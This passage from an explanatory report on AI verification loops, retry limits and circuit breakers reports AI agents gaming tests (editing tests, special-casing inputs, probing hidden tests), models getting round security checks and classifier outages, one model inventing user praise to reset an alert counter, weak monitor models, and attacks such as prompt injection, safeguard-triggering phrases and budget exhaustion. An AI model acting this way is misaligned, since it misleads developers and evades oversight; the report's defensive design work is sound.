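For the software issues, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original correct fix and on an empty fix, and discarded any task where either one passed. This left 349 issues. They also used 103 programming problems, and every issue and problem came in both versions. They told agents not to edit the tests, and to stop if a test contradicted the task. They counted every pass as cheating.

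On the one-off software issues, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short programming problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off versions.

Some passes on the one-off version may be honest mistakes, since an agent could reasonably decide that the test is right and the description out of date. That explanation is less plausible for the conflicting version, because no ordinary program returns two results for one input. To pass, agents edited the tests, wrote special code for the tested inputs, or made a function count its own calls and change its answer. GPT-5 once wrapped a value in an object that compared as equal to any text. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a course project that tested four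 models in 24 pressure scenarios, also found that agents often acknowledged taking a dishonest route to avoid failing.

Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy issues than on impossible versions of hard ones. They suggest that even cheating requires some understanding of the software, which is harder to get in a complex project.

Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original issues. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those issues and stopped agents from editing the tests, which accounted for most of the Claude models' cheating. It didn't prevent the other ways of cheating.

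### Retries and permission to stop

On the same benchmark, letting models submit multiple times with feedback raised their average pass rate on ordinary software issues from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

On these figures, if 5% of a service's tasks had impossible checks, retries would add about 29 ordinary passes and 2.5 dishonest ones per 1,000 tasks. Retrying would be worthwhile unless a dishonest pass did more than about 11 times as much harm as an ordinary pass did good. This estimate somewhat overstates the case for retries, because agents sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks too.

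A lower limit on submissions would prevent only a little of the cheating, since a third of the impossible tasks ended in cheating even with a single submission. The experiment tested only limits of one and ten submissions, so it doesn't show how many rejections it takes before cheating becomes more likely.

Giving the agent an alternative to cheating had a much larger effect. One method was to use strict instructions that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting programming problems, these lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from as much as 92% under loose instructions to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the software issues, the strict instructions made less difference, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

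The loop itself may have weakened the instructions to stop, because the surrounding program kept returning failed tests and prompting the agent to submit again. The researchers then gave the agent a phrase it could submit to flag the task for a person and end the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting issues fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Opus 4.1 was much weaker. Adding this option slightly lowered scores on the original tasks.

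For a verification loop, this suggests building the exit before adjusting the retry limit. The exit should be an action the assistant can take to end the loop, with a reason code that the program can check. In the bridge example, the assistant could report after the first rejection that the archive is offline, and the program could confirm this by requesting the page. The system would then deliver the answer two attempts sooner, with the same caveat it would give after the breaker tripped.

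### Results from 2026

Anthropic runs its own tests with impossible tasks. The table shows results for three models. Those for Claude Opus 4.7 come from allthings.how, and the rest come from *Section 4a* and *Reward Hacking*, two parts of an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. The columns marked "told not to" show runs with an added instruction not to cheat.

| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to | Computer use | Computer use, told not to |
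|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | not given | not given |

Every coding figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests as few as 40 trials per condition. If so, the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% is three trials. The drop for Opus 4.7, from 45% to 12.5%, is harder to attribute to chance. The same kind of instruction barely helped Opus 4.6 on coding, and in computer use that model cheated more often with it than without it. A developer who relies on such an instruction has to retest it with every new model.

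The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 cheats in training exercises at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, and falsely claims less often to have finished a task. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it still found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a faulty security check was blocking every version-control command, and the model rewrote a routine command so that the check wouldn't recognise it. A separate safeguard blocked the attempt. In another, a classifier that approves actions was down, and an almost final version of the model wrote a script to get past future outages.

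A third case, which Anthropic lists as erratic behaviour, involved a counter much like the one in a circuit breaker. Someone had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that no person had answered. The model claimed that a user had praised it, invented the user's name, and reset the count to zero. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why the surrounding program, rather than the model, should keep the count.

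Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a system can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the result depended on how METR scored the cheating it detected. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
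|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

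METR didn't vary the number of retries, so its results can't show whether a lower limit would have reduced the cheating. In one of its examples, though, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. Each retry gives an agent another chance to study the verifier as well as improve its answer, and detailed feedback reveals more about the verifier than a simple pass or fail. Developers can limit what the agent learns by logging the full reason for each failure and giving the generator only what it needs to fix the answer.

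Agents that cheat to pass a check also distort the logs that developers use to choose a retry limit. If an agent cheats on its fourth attempt, that attempt looks productive in the log. People who grade a sample of accepted answers therefore need to read the work itself, because the same tests would pass the cheated answer again.

### Waiting for the limit

The opposite failure is premature surrender, where the agent submits weak work until the circuit breaker trips and the system delivers that work with a caveat. A hard block would keep the weak work from reaching the user, so this problem results from the decision to release unverified answers.

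The concern that an agent will deliberately run down its retry counter comes mainly from incentives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists examples of the model skipping an easy check and includes a test for lazy investigation. These show that developers worry about careless work, which is a different problem.

Suppose that in training an accepted answer scores 1 and an answer released with a caveat scores *c*. Another serious attempt passes with probability *q* and has a cost *e*, for example because the training penalises long outputs. The attempt pays only if

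*q*(1 − *c*) > *e*

Suppose *q* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.1. When *c* is 0.8, a serious attempt gains 0.06, which is less than *e*, so the agent scores better by resubmitting a weak draft. When *c* is 0.4, the attempt gains 0.18, which is more than *e*, so the agent scores better by making it. Scoring caveated answers more generously therefore gives the agent less reason to work toward an answer that doesn't need a caveat.

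**Penalising trips** means lowering *c*. In this example, a serious attempt is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.67. But *c* also has to stay above the value of cheating, which was 0.25 in the earlier example, or the agent will score better by fooling the verifier. If inspections caught only 20% of dishonest passes instead of half, cheating would be worth 0.70, and no value of *c* would both encourage serious attempts and deter cheating. The developer would have to catch more cheating or penalise it more heavily. With a penalty of 2, cheating would be worth 0.40, and a *c* between 0.40 and 0.67 would work.

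The penalty should also depend on why the breaker tripped. An agent can't bring an archive back online, so penalizing it for the outage only adds pressure to cheat. But if outages are never penalized, an agent can avoid the penalty by citing pages that never open. The program should waive the penalty only after confirming that the source exists and is temporarily unavailable.

Requiring distinct attempts prevents an agent from submitting the same draft three times. An agent can pass a text comparison by rewording its draft, and the comparison would also penalise honest agents that anchor on their first draft, as Verma's models did. It is better to require new evidence, a different method or fewer failed tests.

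The rule shouldn't apply when the verifier could not check the answer. If the bridge assistant must submit a different cost each time the archive fails to open, it has to replace a correct figure with a wrong one. The progress test described earlier also creates a conflict, because it ends the loop sooner for an agent that repeats itself. If the evidence contradicts the claim, a "no progress" ending should lead to withholding the answer or escalating the case.

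**Auditing a sample of caveated answers** can reveal when an agent gave up too early, which the program can't detect. The auditor asks whether a reasonable effort would have passed the check. If auditors review 10% of caveated answers and recognise weak work 80% of the time, they have only an 8% chance of catching each case, but an 81% chance of catching an agent at least once if it gives up too early on 20 tasks. Auditing at this rate can therefore detect a habit, although most of the weak answers will already have reached their readers.

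Using a model as the auditor is cheaper but less reliable. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to identify cheating in records of agents' work. The models caught 86 to 89% of it on the short programming problems, but only 42 to 65% on the software issues. In one record, the agent justified a wrong change as "backward compatibility", and the monitoring model accepted that explanation. Weak work may be even harder to identify, because it doesn't necessarily break any rules.

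A developer can test for both failures by mixing two kinds of prepared task into the agent's normal work. Some tasks have a check that cannot be passed honestly, so any pass is dishonest. Others have a solution that the agent has found before, so tripping the breaker suggests that the agent gave up. The developer can also run the same ordinary tasks with different limits. If an agent that normally passes on its second attempt starts to trip the breaker when the limit drops from five attempts to two, it may be adjusting its effort to the limit.

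### Whether the agent should know the limit

If an agent is told how many attempts remain, it can try the most promising repair first and use its last attempt to assemble the best version and explain what is missing. Liu and colleagues' search agent did somewhat better when it was shown how many tool uses remained.

An agent that knows the retry limit knows exactly how many weak drafts it must submit before the system releases one. Knowing the limit may also make the agent more likely to cheat on its last attempt, when the only other outcome is failure.

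If the limit were random, the agent couldn't predict which attempt would be its last. For example, if each rejection had a one-in-three chance of ending the loop, the loop would allow three rejections on average. But a third of the tasks that fail their first check would get no retry, and two identical tasks could end differently for no reason the user could understand.

Limits are also hard to keep secret. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of theirs, and an agent trained in a loop that always ends after three rejections can learn that number. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. The policy should therefore work even if the agent knows the limit.

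The developer can tell the agent its remaining budget and how to report a check that it can't pass. The agent also needs to know that reaching the limit doesn't guarantee release. After the breaker trips, the surrounding program uses the recorded reasons to select whether to release the answer with a caveat, withhold it or escalate it, so the agent can't obtain a particular outcome just by using up its attempts.

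### Attacks that exhaust a budget

Outsiders can exploit a verification loop by making the verifier reject good work, even when the generator does nothing wrong. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) demonstrated this on safeguards, the models and filters that block unsafe requests, by making them block harmless ones. Most earlier research had tried to get harmful requests past safeguards.

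Zhang and colleagues' strongest attack added a phrase of about 30 characters to users' requests, which included maths, programming and reading questions. Llama Guard 3, a screening model, then blocked more than 97% of them. The attacker in this experiment had a lot of access, knowing the safeguard's internal parameters and being able to alter the text that the user's software sent with each request. In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the training data of a ChatGPT model, which then refused 78% of requests. The safeguards they tested are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products. But any verifier that reads web pages, documents or messages may be reading text that an outsider wrote.

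A false rejection wastes more resources in a loop, because the system may use up all its attempts on the blocked task. Limiting the attempts per task also doesn't limit the number of tasks. With a limit of five attempts per task, an attacker who starts 10,000 tasks can force 50,000 attempts.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of security risks, calls this kind of problem unbounded consumption. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers denial of service, in which legitimate users lose access, and "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the provider's bill. The entry was tenth on the 2025 list and rose to sixth in 2026, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

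Agents are one reason to take the risk more seriously. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request can lead to dozens or hundreds of operations, including long reasoning, calls to other services and repeated retries of a failed step. He said the result is much the same whether an attacker caused the problem or an agent got stuck in a loop. The unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues describe are therefore a security weakness even if ordinary users never trigger them.

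A rejection limit also doesn't limit how long a model reasons within an attempt. If hostile input leads a model to reason for an hour before it writes anything, the verifier has nothing to reject and the rejection count stays at zero. Each attempt needs its own limit on time and tokens, and the task needs a limit on total cost.

OWASP recommends several defences that apply to verification loops:

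| Defence | Use in a verification loop |
|---|---|
| Limits on input size | Reject oversized material before the first attempt |
| User quotas | Limit the total attempts that one account can cause |
| Timeouts | End an attempt that produces no answer |
| Limits on queued and total actions | Count retries and the actions that follow from them |
| Monitoring for unusual use | Look for accounts or sources that cause many trips |
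| Graceful degradation | Keep part of the service running under heavy load |

A service under load can degrade gracefully by accepting fewer tasks, giving shorter answers or postponing work that isn't urgent. But if it saves computing power by skipping verification, an attacker can turn off the verifier by sending enough traffic.

### Attacks that force a release

Attackers can exploit a circuit breaker that releases unverified answers. An attacker who plants a false figure but can't get it past the verifier may still be able to keep the verifier from finishing its check. If so, the breaker trips and the system delivers the false figure with a caveat. Readers in the previous section's trials often acted on caveated answers, so the attack may still succeed.

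Anthropic's September system card has some evidence that a fallback can be a weak point. The company tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads, making ten attempts in each of 110 web-browsing scenarios. With the product's extra safeguards turned off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Of those 29, 21 were among the roughly 16% of attempts in which the system had handed the session to another Claude model because of the topic.

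By these figures, attacks succeeded in about 12% of attempts with a handover and under 1% of the rest. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because testers had developed the attacks on Opus 4.7 and the usual fallback was its successor, Opus 4.8. With the full safeguards on, no attack succeeded. The result shows that a system's security can depend on what it does after a check intervenes, although it concerns a change of model rather than a circuit breaker.

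An attack also undermines the case for delivering an answer with a caveat, which depends on the outage being unrelated to whether the bridge's cost is right. That is true of an ordinary outage, but an attacker causes one because the cost is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a circuit breaker trips 1,000 times because the verifier could not open a source. Ordinary outages cause 950 of the trips, and 90% of the answers in those cases are right. Attacks cause the other 50, and all of those answers are wrong. A warning sign, such as instructions to the model hidden in a web page, appears in 80% of the attacks and 2% of the ordinary cases.

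| Trips | Number | Right answers | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 855 | 86% |
| No warning sign | 941 | 838 | 89% |
| Warning sign | 59 | 17 | 29% |

In the earlier cost example, the system delivered an answer with a caveat if the answer had a 60% to 93% chance of being right. If the system ignored the warning sign, it would deliver all 1,000 answers, including the 50 false ones. Using the sign would lead it to withhold 59 answers, which would block 40 of the attacks but also hold back 17 correct answers.

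This calculation understates the case for withholding the answer. An ordinary mistake may be harmless, but an attacker chooses the false answer that does the most damage. Attackers also adapt, so if the system releases answers after suspicious trips, they have a reason to cause more trips, and the share of attacks among them will grow. Withholding the answer limits the attacker to denying the user a result.

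Denying results is still harmful, so the system should withhold as little as possible. It can first repeat the check without the suspicious material. If the claim then passes because an independent source supports it, the system can deliver it as verified. Otherwise it can withhold that claim, deliver the others that passed, and report that it found suspicious material. Any action that already needed a hard block stays blocked.

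The report shouldn't send the reader back to the suspicious source. The caveat for the bridge suggested trying the archive again later. That is good advice after an ordinary outage, but it is dangerous if someone has tampered with the page. For this reason code, the program should use a different fixed sentence, one that directs the reader to an independent contact.

Escalation is better when the task is urgent or the withheld answer matters a great deal. The reviewer needs to see the suspicious material as quoted evidence, separate from the agent's own account. An attacker can flood reviewers with cases, so the system should group breaker trips that involve the same source or account into one case and limit how many cases each account can create.

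The service-wide breaker needs the same distinction. An attacker who causes enough trips could open it, and every user's new tasks would then skip the check. If the trips come mainly from a few accounts or sources, the service should restrict those and keep the verifier running for other users. If it can't tell whether the cause is a fault or an attack, it should hold any answer that could do serious harm until the verifier is working again.
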